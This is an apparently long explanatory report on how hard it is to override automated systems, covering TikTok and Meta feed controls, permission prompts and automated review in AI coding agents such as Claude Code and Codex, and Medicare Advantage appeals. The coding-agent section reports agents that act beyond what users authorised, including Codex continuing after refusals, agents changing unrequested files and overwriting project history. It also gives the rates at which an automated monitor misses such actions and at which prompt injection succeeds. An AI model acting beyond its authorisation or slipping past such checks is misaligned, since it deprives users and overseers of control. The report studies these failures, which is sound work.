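A relapse came after the account had started watching again, so it doesn't mean that the override expired by itself. The feed should change if a person's tastes have changed, but someone trying to give up gambling could undo 200 videos' worth of effort in a weak moment. The experiment had no accounts that stopped pressing the button and only skipped the topic, so it doesn't show how long a rejection lasts if the user does nothing more.

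TikTok's button did far better in this test than YouTube's did in Mozilla's, but that isn't evidence that platforms have improved their controls. Liu and colleagues had found much the same on YouTube's home page in 2022, using simulated accounts as consistent as those of Kaplan and colleagues. Real people also like, share and search, and they seldom reject every video on a topic. Kaplan and colleagues accept that users who say the button doesn't work may be describing their own experience correctly, since a statistically significant fall can be smaller than those users expected.

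Platforms' explanations may not help users work out what happened. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything.

### A feed choice that kept resetting

Switching to a feed without profiling should be a stronger override than rejecting videos one at a time, because it replaces the whole ranking. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates this choice through three articles:

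- Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one option not based on profiling for each of their recommender systems. According to *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025), this also applies to personalised advertisements.
- Article 27(3) requires platforms with several ways of ordering content to let people choose between them directly and easily, on the screen where the content appears.
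- Article 25 bans designs that deceive or manipulate people, or otherwise seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. Lawyers call these *dark patterns*. The act's preamble covers designs that do this "either on purpose or in effect", so a platform can break the rule without meaning to.

None of these articles sets a minimum effect for a "not interested" button.

In April 2025 Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights organisation, and other groups complained to the Irish regulator that Meta didn't let people keep a non-profiled feed on Facebook and Instagram. Golunova (2025), in *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right*, reports that Bits of Freedom brought a fast-track case in Amsterdam after talks with Meta failed. The District Court ruled on 2 October 2025, four weeks before a Dutch general election.

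The court went through the apps screen by screen, as CADE's *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose* describes.

| Screen | Getting to a non-profiled option | Lawful? |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram home, iPhone and web | Switch from "For You" on the same screen | Yes |
| Instagram home, Android | Find a switch behind the logo | No |
| Instagram Reels (short videos) | Find a switch behind a label or by swiping | No |
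| Facebook home | Open a menu, then a separate page of feeds | No |
| Facebook Reels | No such option | No |
| Comments on both | Switch to "Latest" on the same screen | Yes |

Both platforms went back to the profiled feed when someone moved to another section or closed and reopened the app, so people who found the switch had to keep using it. Staff at the University of Delaware reset students' thermostats at most once a day, but Meta's apps could undo a choice many times a day. A step that looks trivial in a single test can become a burden when repeated this often. With invented numbers, if switching takes five seconds and a person opens the app ten times a day, keeping the chosen feed takes about five hours a year.

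Meta's design returned users to the default feed when they opened the app. The court reasoned that selecting a non-profiled feed is a deliberate choice, and that moving around the app isn't a decision to reverse it. It found it plausible that having to choose repeatedly would cause "choice fatigue", and held that the reset was a dark pattern, according to DLA Piper's *The Amsterdam court putting the DSA into practice* (2025).

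The court gave Meta two weeks to make the choice persist across sections and after restarts, and to make it easy to reach on the screens where it had not been. The penalty for non-compliance was €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. The orders covered only users in the Netherlands. The court refused to make Meta label its feeds "Profiled".

People who chose the alternative feed lost direct access to features such as messages, according to Bits of Freedom (2025). The court didn't order a change to this because the organisation hadn't asked for one.

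### Appeals and compliance

Meta argued that the European Commission and other European regulators should handle the matter, not national courts. It also told the District Court that the changes would take six to twelve months and that any orders should end with the election. In *Ineffective by design*, Fabbri (2026) takes the last two arguments together as a sign that Meta didn't intend to comply at all. That goes too far, because a company could honestly believe that permanent changes take a long time and that only an election justified a fast-track order. But Meta's estimate was much too long, since it made the changes for most Dutch users on 6 January 2026, 96 days after the ruling.

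By late October Meta had shortened its estimate, telling the appeal court that it would finish by the end of January. It said the work affected the core of its systems and needed testing and approval from Apple and Google. The judges accepted that a quicker temporary fix would be riskier and save little time. Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2025:2886* (2025), dated the day before the election, suspended enforcement until 31 December, so the old design was still in place when the Dutch voted.

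Meta later dropped its challenge to the finding that it had broken the law, though it still disputes the finding and plans to contest it in full proceedings. On 10 March 2026, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the orders in *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. At €100,000 a day, Meta would have reached the old maximum in 50 days, which the judges thought was too weak an incentive for a company of its size.

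The judges rejected another of its complaints, that Instagram users wouldn't understand a small downward arrow beside "For You", because they thought it plausible that people would recognise the arrow as a menu. Meta can therefore still put the non-profiled feed behind a menu, as long as it is on the right screen and easy to recognise.

Bits of Freedom then spent months checking whether Meta had complied. Two months after the change, about 4% of users still had the old interface, which Meta blamed on bugs and other technical problems. Meta also often shows different versions of a screen to different groups of users, so when a tester saw the wrong screen, it could be an experiment, a bug or a breach of the order. In August 2026, Bits of Freedom concluded in *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* that Meta now seemed to be following all the orders.

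The audits required by the DSA might miss a control that does not last. Solarova and colleagues describe how auditors use methods from financial reporting to check that a control exists and works at the time of the inspection. An auditor who selected the chronological feed and saw it appear could record a working control, even if the setting reverted within hours. A benchmark would have to check the setting again later.

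The improvement may not be permanent either. Meta has appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, and Fabbri notes that the old design could return if Meta wins. EDRi's *Court again rules in favour of Bits of Freedom* points out that people in other EU countries must wait longer for the same choice.

### What low use proves

Kaplan and colleagues quote TikTok's advice that the best way to shape the feed is to "simply use and enjoy the app". This assumes that what people watch (their *revealed preferences*) is a good guide to what they want, perhaps better than what they say (their *stated preferences*). The assumption has some merit, since somebody who complains about celebrity gossip may still enjoy it. Mozilla's volunteers were also probably less happy with YouTube than most users, because they had signed up to report videos they regretted.

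People sometimes watch things they wish they hadn't. In preliminary findings against Meta in July 2026, quoted by Fabbri, the European Commission said that features such as highly personalised recommendations shift the brain into "autopilot mode" and feed compulsive use. If so, watch time partly measures what people fail to stop watching. Someone may press "Not Interested" on sports betting videos in the morning and then watch them at midnight, and a feed that relies on watch time will tend to keep recommending them.

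Platforms can also argue that few people would choose a non-profiled feed. Fabbri and DLA Piper leave open whether users will use the option. The Commission was still looking for data in August 2025, when it invited bids for research on questions such as how often people switch.

Even a very low rate of use before the Dutch ruling would be weak evidence of what people wanted. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 users would prefer a non-profiled feed, but only 60 of them find it. Everyone opens the app ten times a day, and those 60 switch to the non-profiled feed on two of the ten visits. That feed would then account for 1.2% of all visits. If their choice lasted, it would account for 6%, and if everyone who wanted the feed also found it, 20%. People's preferences are the same in all three cases. Losing easy access to messages would reduce use further.

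Mozilla's experiment suggests that even a small obstacle can discourage feedback. YouTube's own controls take at least two clicks from a recommendation, while Mozilla's button took one. People with the button gave about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 in a group that had only YouTube's controls. The difference wasn't statistically significant, because a few people gave very large amounts of feedback. Among people who gave feedback 50 times or fewer, the rates were 50 and 23, and that difference was significant. Selecting people by how much feedback they gave makes the second comparison less reliable, since the button was meant to change that amount, but the rate was roughly twice as high with the button in both comparisons.

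Meta may already have the data for a better test. For two months, about 4% of users kept the old interface while the rest had the new one. If Meta chose that 4% at random, it could compare how often the two groups used the non-profiled feed. Much higher use in the new interface would mean that the old design had kept people from using that feed. Equally low use in both would support the view that most people prefer the profiled feed.

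## Permission prompts and interruptions in AI coding agents

Unlike recommendation feeds, many AI coding agents prompt the user for permission before they act. The user describes a task, such as fixing a bug, in ordinary language. The agent chooses an action, carries it out on the user's computer, and uses the result to choose the next one. It can read and edit files, fetch web pages and run *shell commands*, which are text instructions to the operating system. A shell command might run a harmless test or delete a folder.

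Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask for approval before every file edit and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing most of these prompts with an automated check. By default, the agent now goes ahead without waiting for the user's approval, unless the check blocks the action or the user steps in.

### Ways to overrule an agent

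| Override | When it happens | Main cost to the user | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a permission prompt | Before an action | Understanding the action | That action only |
| Reject a plan | Before the agent edits anything | Reading the plan | Until the next plan |
| Interrupt | While the agent works | Watching it | Until the agent resumes |
| Undo | Afterwards | Finding the error | Lasting, if the action is reversible |
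| Write a standing rule | In advance | Foreseeing what could go wrong | Until someone changes the rule |
| Switch mode | At any time | Knowing the modes | One session, or longer through a setting |

Refusing a prompt takes one keypress, but working out whether to refuse can take much longer. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most prompts show only a raw command on a single line. Prompts for file edits are more informative and often compare the old and new text. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script. The command looks routine, but its effect depends on code in the script that the prompt doesn't show. Of the 290 reports about agents and files in that study, 105 involved problems with user review. In 80 of those the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was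 uninformative, so some had both problems.

Refusing one action may not prevent what the user objects to, because agents usually look for another way to finish the task. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. Users will often be glad that an agent found another way, but someone who refuses to let it read a password file may object to any action that needs the password. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let people choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach.

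Rejecting a plan can prevent many wrong actions at once. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the project and proposes changes, and the user can approve the plan or ask for revisions. Reviewing the plan only catches mistakes that are visible in it.

### Asking, rules, isolation and automated checks

An agent that asks permission before each action lets the user stop any of them, but answering takes up much of the time the agent was supposed to save. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues complained of having to click something every ten seconds.

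Standing rules can reduce how often an agent asks for permission. A user might allow an agent to run tests, require it to ask before it sends code elsewhere, and forbid it to delete anything. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether such rules also protect users better against overreach. In the study, 113 Americans who didn't work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other seven, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond them.

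One group approved or denied every action. The second group approved or denied ten actions selected by a language model, including all seven that were out of scope. The third group wrote rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

| | Approved every action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
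| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Out-of-scope actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest out-of-scope actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them as prompts. They approved 67% of the out-of-scope actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed every action by hand. Perhaps writing rules made them feel protected, but the experiment didn't test this. Yan added people to the rules group after the random assignment, and the group's difference from automated review was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

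Users can welcome an action that goes beyond what they asked for. Among people who decided whether to allow each action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked it to. They may have been glad of the help.

A *sandbox* is an isolated workspace that limits an agent's commands to certain resources, such as particular folders or websites. It can contain a mistake even if nobody notices it. But each new capability needs configuring, and work that requires wider access breaks the isolation. A sandbox also can't prevent unwanted changes to the files an agent can reach inside it. Another interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, and the agent changed others as well.

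The remaining design has a second AI model review the agent's actions. This feature is called auto mode in Claude Code and Auto-review in Codex. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes auto mode at launch. The agent could read files and edit those inside the project without review, because the user could inspect and reverse the edits later. The second model reviewed shell commands, web requests and other actions with more potential for harm. It received the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations couldn't lead it to a bad decision.

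The review's quick first stage flagged anything suspicious, and its slower second stage reconsidered those flags. Anthropic tested the review on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised.

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Unauthorised actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

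The second stage removed almost all the mistaken blocks but let more unauthorised actions through. The 17% is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a request to tidy up some proposed changes doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the project's history.

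When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer method without trying to bypass the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people supervised Claude Code before auto mode existed. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% among users with around ten sessions.

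Anthropic suggests that experienced users move from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. This makes sense, because someone who can refuse each action has less need to interrupt. The Decoder played down the change, writing in a heading that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit the data, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but about 91% of experienced users' turns still ran without an interruption.

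The shift to automatic approval probably doesn't explain the whole rise in interruptions. If new and experienced users interrupted equally often in the same kind of session, and sessions had about the same number of turns, people would have to interrupt 21% of turns in fully auto-approved sessions and only 1% in the others to raise the average from 5% to 9%. A gap that large seems unlikely. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks or notice problems sooner.

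Many interruptions aren't corrections. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 of them, and these were the most common:

| Why users interrupted | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
| They had enough help to continue on their own | 7% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
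| To change the requirements | 5% |

If the 32% applies to experienced users, they interrupted to supply context or corrections in only about 3% of turns. In some of those turns, the user must have been adding information they had forgotten to give rather than correcting the agent's mistake.

The data cover one company's product, and selection may skew the comparison between new and experienced users. The comparison included only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published in February 2026 had averaged about five a day. People who disliked supervising an agent may have quit long before reaching 750. New users also got permission prompts by default, whether or not they wanted them. For privacy reasons, Anthropic couldn't inspect the conversations directly, so it relied on Claude to classify them.

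Fewer interventions can also mean that an agent needs less correcting. Among Anthropic staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

Supervising agents by interrupting them seems to be common outside Anthropic's data too. Salerno and colleagues found that 69.2% of the 107 people who answered the survey's permission questions interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary. About half checked the result at the end, and 40.2% said they let agents run with little active monitoring. People could choose several answers, so the same person may watch closely during one task and hardly at all during another.

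### Prompts approved and plans rejected

By August 2026, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but rejecting 39% of its plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many people approve prompts without reading them.

The two figures alone don't prove that people scrutinize plans more closely than permission prompts, though they may well do so. Most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. A plan contains many decisions, and an objection to any one could lead someone to reject it. If people objected to 3% of individual decisions and a typical plan contained 16, they would reject 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39% of plans, without any extra scrutiny. The number 16 is invented, and the calculation assumes that a user's objections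 to different parts of a plan are independent, which they wouldn't be. Rejecting a plan can also just mean asking for a revision, because the option in Claude Code is "No, keep planning".

People's own accounts are better evidence that they don't read every prompt. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them, and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee with three hours to deliver some work said they read nothing under such pressure and only tested the result.

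Many people also remove the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which permits almost as much. It isn't clear whether those are percentages of all users or only of those with rules. If they cover only those with rules, about 24% of all users had a rule this broad. A quarter of interactive sessions began in *bypass mode*, which turns off nearly all permission checks.

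The 97% therefore covers only the prompts that people still saw. Someone who allows every shell command approves thousands of actions with one decision, but none of those later actions counts as an approved prompt.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

To find out whether people would notice a dangerous command, Anthropic commissioned a study of 1,053 paid professional testers working on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was deliberately changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the evaluation measured.

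Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused only six (5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed, perhaps because those commands were harder to recognise as dangerous. Adding a human reviewer to auto mode's check would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

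Testers also refused less often as sessions went on, from about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits the pattern of alert fatigue in hospitals, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing of the dangerous prompt at random. If testers who clicked quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, some of the drop could be due to differences between testers rather than fatigue.

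The testers had less reason to be careful than people working on their own projects. A dangerous command could not destroy months of their work, and they may have assumed that a test environment was safe. But knowing that someone was evaluating them could have made them more careful. The 13.6% is therefore not a good estimate of the share of dangerous commands that ordinary users refuse, though they would have to refuse far more than that to match the check's 89%.

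In Yan's experiment, people who reviewed every action refused 60% of the out-of-scope ones. But they saw only 18 prompts, seven of them for out-of-scope actions, and each prompt described the action's effect in plain language. Anthropic's testers had to notice a single dangerous command among routine ones. People may review well when problems are common and easy to understand, but poorly when problems are rare and technical. Neither experiment varied these conditions, so this explanation still needs testing.

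### What the automated check misses

A check that recognises dangerous commands may still miss actions that the user doesn't want. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test of auto mode run in April. The researchers gave Claude Code 128 requests with a clear aim but unclear limits, for example because the user hadn't specified exactly what the agent could change. The agent took 253 actions that altered something, and auto mode let through 81% of those that went beyond what the user had authorised.

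This was partly because the check didn't review edits to project files, which made up 93 of the actions. Among the 160 actions it did review, it still missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

These results don't contradict the 89%, because Ji and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous requests, while Anthropic's study used clearly dangerous commands. Anthropic also strengthened the check after April. The test by Ji and colleagues shows that the check can do badly when it is hard to work out what the user meant. It doesn't show that manual approval is better, because they didn't report how people would have done on the same requests.

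An agent can finish a task and still exceed its limits. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) introduces a benchmark that gives agents harmless tasks and separately records whether they complete each task and whether they do anything outside its scope.

Organisations can add their own restrictions. According to the software company Hyrax, the health company Garner Health set auto mode to block messages to other people, such as Slack messages, because the default check didn't cover them. A user would want to stop a message to the wrong colleague even if it might do no serious damage. The interviews by Salerno and colleagues contain milder examples that a check for danger would not be expected to block, such as an agent that created extra files and rewrote a project's introductory page without being asked.

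Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Another AI model graded the sessions, counting harm as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database.

This evidence comes from people's own work, unlike the tester study's, but users chose their modes and may have used them for different tasks. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so without the real flagging rates it can't show which mode leads to less harm overall. To take invented rates, suppose the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Then 10,000 sessions of each kind would include about six with serious harm under manual approval and seven in auto mode, even though a smaller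 percentage of flagged sessions involved serious harm in auto mode.

Trajectory Labs, an outside company Anthropic hired, tested Claude Code and Codex against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Without these safeguards, the rates were 0.09% for the Claude models and 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

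Auto-review prevented about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, while almost no attacks would have succeeded against Claude even without auto mode. The test favours Claude as a whole but can't show which company has the better check. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome, since it sells Claude Code and wants customers to leave agents working for longer. But it seems to trust the check, as its staff told the software developer Simon Willison (2026) that almost everyone at the company uses auto mode. The strongest evidence for auto mode is the comparison on clearly dangerous commands, where the gap is too large to dismiss as a side effect of using paid testers. The evidence is much weaker for vague requests and for actions that are merely unwanted.

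### Making auto mode the default

From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode for people who hadn't chosen a default. Those who had chosen another mode kept it, though Claude Code could prompt them once to switch. Defaults set by an administrator also stayed in place. Enterprise customers and those using Claude through cloud providers had to opt in at first. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode is the default in recent versions on every plan for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor, except for organisations with Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law.

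The change therefore didn't automatically reach people who had set Claude Code to start in bypass mode, although they had the most to gain from a safeguard. It mainly affected people who had been seeing prompts, some of whom read them carefully. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it said the check was "arguably a regression" for careful reviewers and did not replace careful review of important systems. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

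Users who know how can easily switch from auto mode back to manual approval. In the terminal, pressing Shift+Tab once does this for the current session, and a setting makes manual approval the default for future sessions. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, administrators can set an organisation's starting mode but still let people change it, or they can remove auto mode altogether. They can also forbid particular actions in every mode.

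Claude Code gives people more reminders to enter auto mode than to leave it. In manual mode, a prompt for a shell command can include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode", and the prompt to approve a plan lists the same switch first. Someone already in auto mode sees few prompts, so there is no equivalent point at which to offer manual approval. A notice about the new default appears at the start of the first affected session, and in the terminal it appears only once. The Californian thermostats similarly offered to make energy-saving changes permanent, but not changes that used more energy.

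In auto mode, the user's main job shifts from refusing actions beforehand to interrupting the agent while it works. Interrupting works well when a long task is slowly going wrong, because the user can stop the agent after a few bad edits. It offers little protection against a single command that finishes before anyone has read it. In its February study, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of agent actions on its service for software developers were irreversible, although the rate for Claude Code may be different.

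To interrupt an agent, people also have to be watching it. Vorwerck (2026), writing for Anthropic in *Running auto mode in production*, argues that reviewing every command becomes a bottleneck when sessions last for hours or several run at once. That is a good reason not to rely on prompts, but someone running five agents can't watch them all closely either. More than half of the people surveyed by Salerno and colleagues wanted a lasting record of what agents had done, which would at least help them find mistakes afterwards.

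Auto mode removes another opportunity for correction by encouraging Claude to keep working instead of stopping to ask questions. In February, Anthropic called such stops an important kind of oversight. On complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and 35% of all its stops were to offer a choice between approaches. When Claude asks a question, the user can correct a misunderstanding they hadn't noticed. Claude still asks when the user's instructions explicitly call for it, but users have to think to include this.

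### Overruling the safeguard

The check can also be wrong, and then the user has to overrule it. For many blocked actions, Claude can ask the user for permission. But auto mode never approves some actions, such as sending private code or passwords to an outside service. To do one of these, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

This is override friction applied to the safeguard itself, much like the nearly hard stop on drug orders in Philadelphia. It prevents a hurried approval from irreversibly releasing confidential data, but it also burdens people with a good reason to share the material. Switching modes takes one keypress, far less effort than calling a hospital pharmacy. However, every later command also goes back to manual approval until the user switches again, and people may miss dangers that the check would have caught. Allowing a single exception would keep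 the check in place for everything else, but it would also create another prompt that people could approve out of habit.

Most mistaken blocks should do the user little harm, because the agent usually finds another method. The main risk is that the agent substitutes a worse method than the one the user wanted and the user doesn't notice, because they may see only that the task is finished.

### Correcting a misunderstanding in conversation

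When a user notices that an AI system has misunderstood, explaining the problem often helps. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied 249,834 conversations from April and May 2026 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's general chatbot, excluding Claude Code. About half contained what the researchers call friction, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress. This is broader than override friction and includes vague requests and factual errors.

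Users actively tried to recover in 78.7% of the conversations with friction, most often through repair, which meant correcting the misunderstanding or supplying missing information. Per 1,000 conversations, the figures imply about 497 with friction, 247 in which users attempted a repair, and 153 in which the repair had a productive outcome.

When users challenged the model's reasoning, outcomes were productive in 81.5% of cases, compared with 76.8% when they corrected a factual error. Rewording the request without changing its substance worked less well, and about a fifth of those attempts led to confusion, delay or no progress. Users who say what is wrong may give the model more useful information than those who only reword the request. They may also have had easier problems, because it is simpler to point out a wrong date than to explain why an essay doesn't sound right.

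A productive outcome doesn't necessarily mean that the user got what they wanted, since the researchers also counted clarification and learning. An AI model did the classifying, using instructions that the researchers had refined for each category until it agreed with them on ten sample conversations. Ten is very few, and because those conversations were used to write the instructions, agreement on them doesn't show how accurate the model was on the rest. The study also couldn't count errors that left no trace in the conversation, or people who gave up and closed the chat.

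When a chatbot misunderstands a request, the user can usually ignore the text it produces. A coding agent, however, may have edited 20 files before the user notices the misunderstanding. The user then has to explain what went wrong and make sure the agent reverses every unwanted change without undoing the useful ones. People can run tests to check whether the repaired code works, but the tests can pass even if the agent also changed something it should have left alone.

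## Why few overrides do not mean few errors

An error that nobody contests usually leaves no record, so a count of overrides can't show how many errors a system makes. Appeals against American health insurers illustrate the problem well because the government collects figures on how often people appeal and how often they win.

### Appeals against refusals of care

Medicare is the US government's health insurance, mainly for people aged 65 and over. In Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide the cover and require advance approval for expensive services such as hospital stays and chemotherapy. An insurer's refusal stands unless the patient or their doctor appeals.

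Medicare Advantage insurers refused 4.1 million prior authorization requests in full or in part in 2024, or 7.7% of the total, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the refusals that were appealed. Out of every 100 refusals, about nine were reversed at least in part, two were upheld on appeal, and 89 were never appealed.

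In 2025, large insurers covering 69% of Medicare Advantage members refused 12% of standard requests and reversed 67% of the refusals that people appealed, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). Insurers didn't have to publish the number of appeals, so the latest figure for the share of refusals appealed is still from 2024.

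The rise from 7.7% to 12% doesn't necessarily mean insurers became stricter. KFF weighted the 2025 figures by each insurer's membership, whereas the 2024 figure counts every request equally. Weighting by membership gives more influence to UnitedHealth, a very large insurer that in 2024 handled few requests per member and refused an unusually high share of them.

Many of these refusals involve no AI, and the figures don't show which ones do. A bill in Congress, the Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act, would make Medicare Advantage insurers report how many requests they approved or refused using technology such as AI.

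### The nH Predict lawsuit

The best-known dispute over automated refusals concerns nH Predict, a program from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) describes the case of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died. His estate leads a class action that began in November 2023.

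The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement. The program compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients, then predicts how much care the patient will need after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs allege that employees had to keep nursing-home stays within 1% of the predicted length or face discipline. They also allege that the company refused to show patients the program's reports, and that it often denied coverage again soon after a patient won an appeal, which would mean that even successful overrides often didn't last.

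UnitedHealth denies this. Its subsidiary Optum told Becker's (*Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*) that the tool helps families and care providers plan, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. Humana faces a similar lawsuit, and in its *Answer to Amended Complaint* (2025) it denies using nH Predict to refuse coverage.

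No court has decided who is right. In its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed five of the seven claims against UnitedHealth because federal law preempts them. It let the other two proceed, for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith, partly because UnitedHealth's policies state that its clinical staff and physicians make coverage decisions. The judge also excused the plaintiffs from finishing the four-level appeals process, since a patient who kept getting new refusals could never reach the end of it. But at that stage the judge had to treat the plaintiffs' allegations as true.

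Senate investigators reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The court cited this finding in March 2026 when it ordered the company to hand over internal records from as far back as 2017, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't show how much of the increase came from the algorithm rather than naviHealth's other practices, or how many of the extra refusals were wrong.

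The case is still some way from trial. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, UnitedHealth Group again denies the central allegations and notes that the court hasn't certified a class. In May, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to request certification and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. Both dates may have moved, because the court asked the parties at a hearing to propose extensions (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026). Georgetown Law lists another scheduling order from 18 September.

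People often repeat the complaint's claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". The plaintiffs base this on their belief that more than 90% of appealed refusals are reversed. They also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, a figure they took from a study of a different insurance market, the plans sold under the Affordable Care Act. Even if both numbers were right for UnitedHealth, the reversal rate would cover only about two of every 1,000 refusals, and we would not know how many of the other 998 were wrong.

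### What appeals can't show

Suppose people appeal 10% of refusals and win 80% of those appeals, and that appeals always reach the right answer. Of every 100 refusals, ten are appealed, and eight of those turn out to be wrong. Nobody has checked the other 90, so the error rate could be anywhere from 8%, if all of those were right, to 98%, if all were wrong.

In general, if people appeal a share *a* of refusals and win a share *v* of those appeals, the error rate *e* must satisfy

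a × v ≤ e ≤ a × v + (1 − a)

The economist Charles Manski developed bounds of this kind in work including *Anatomy of the Selection Problem* (1989). The gap between the upper and lower bounds is 1 − a, the share of refusals that nobody appealed, so a more accurate appeals process wouldn't narrow it. The 2024 Medicare Advantage figures give bounds of 9.3% and 97.8%.

The correction rate is just as uncertain. The two insurers in this invented example would publish identical statistics:

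| Per 100 refusals | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
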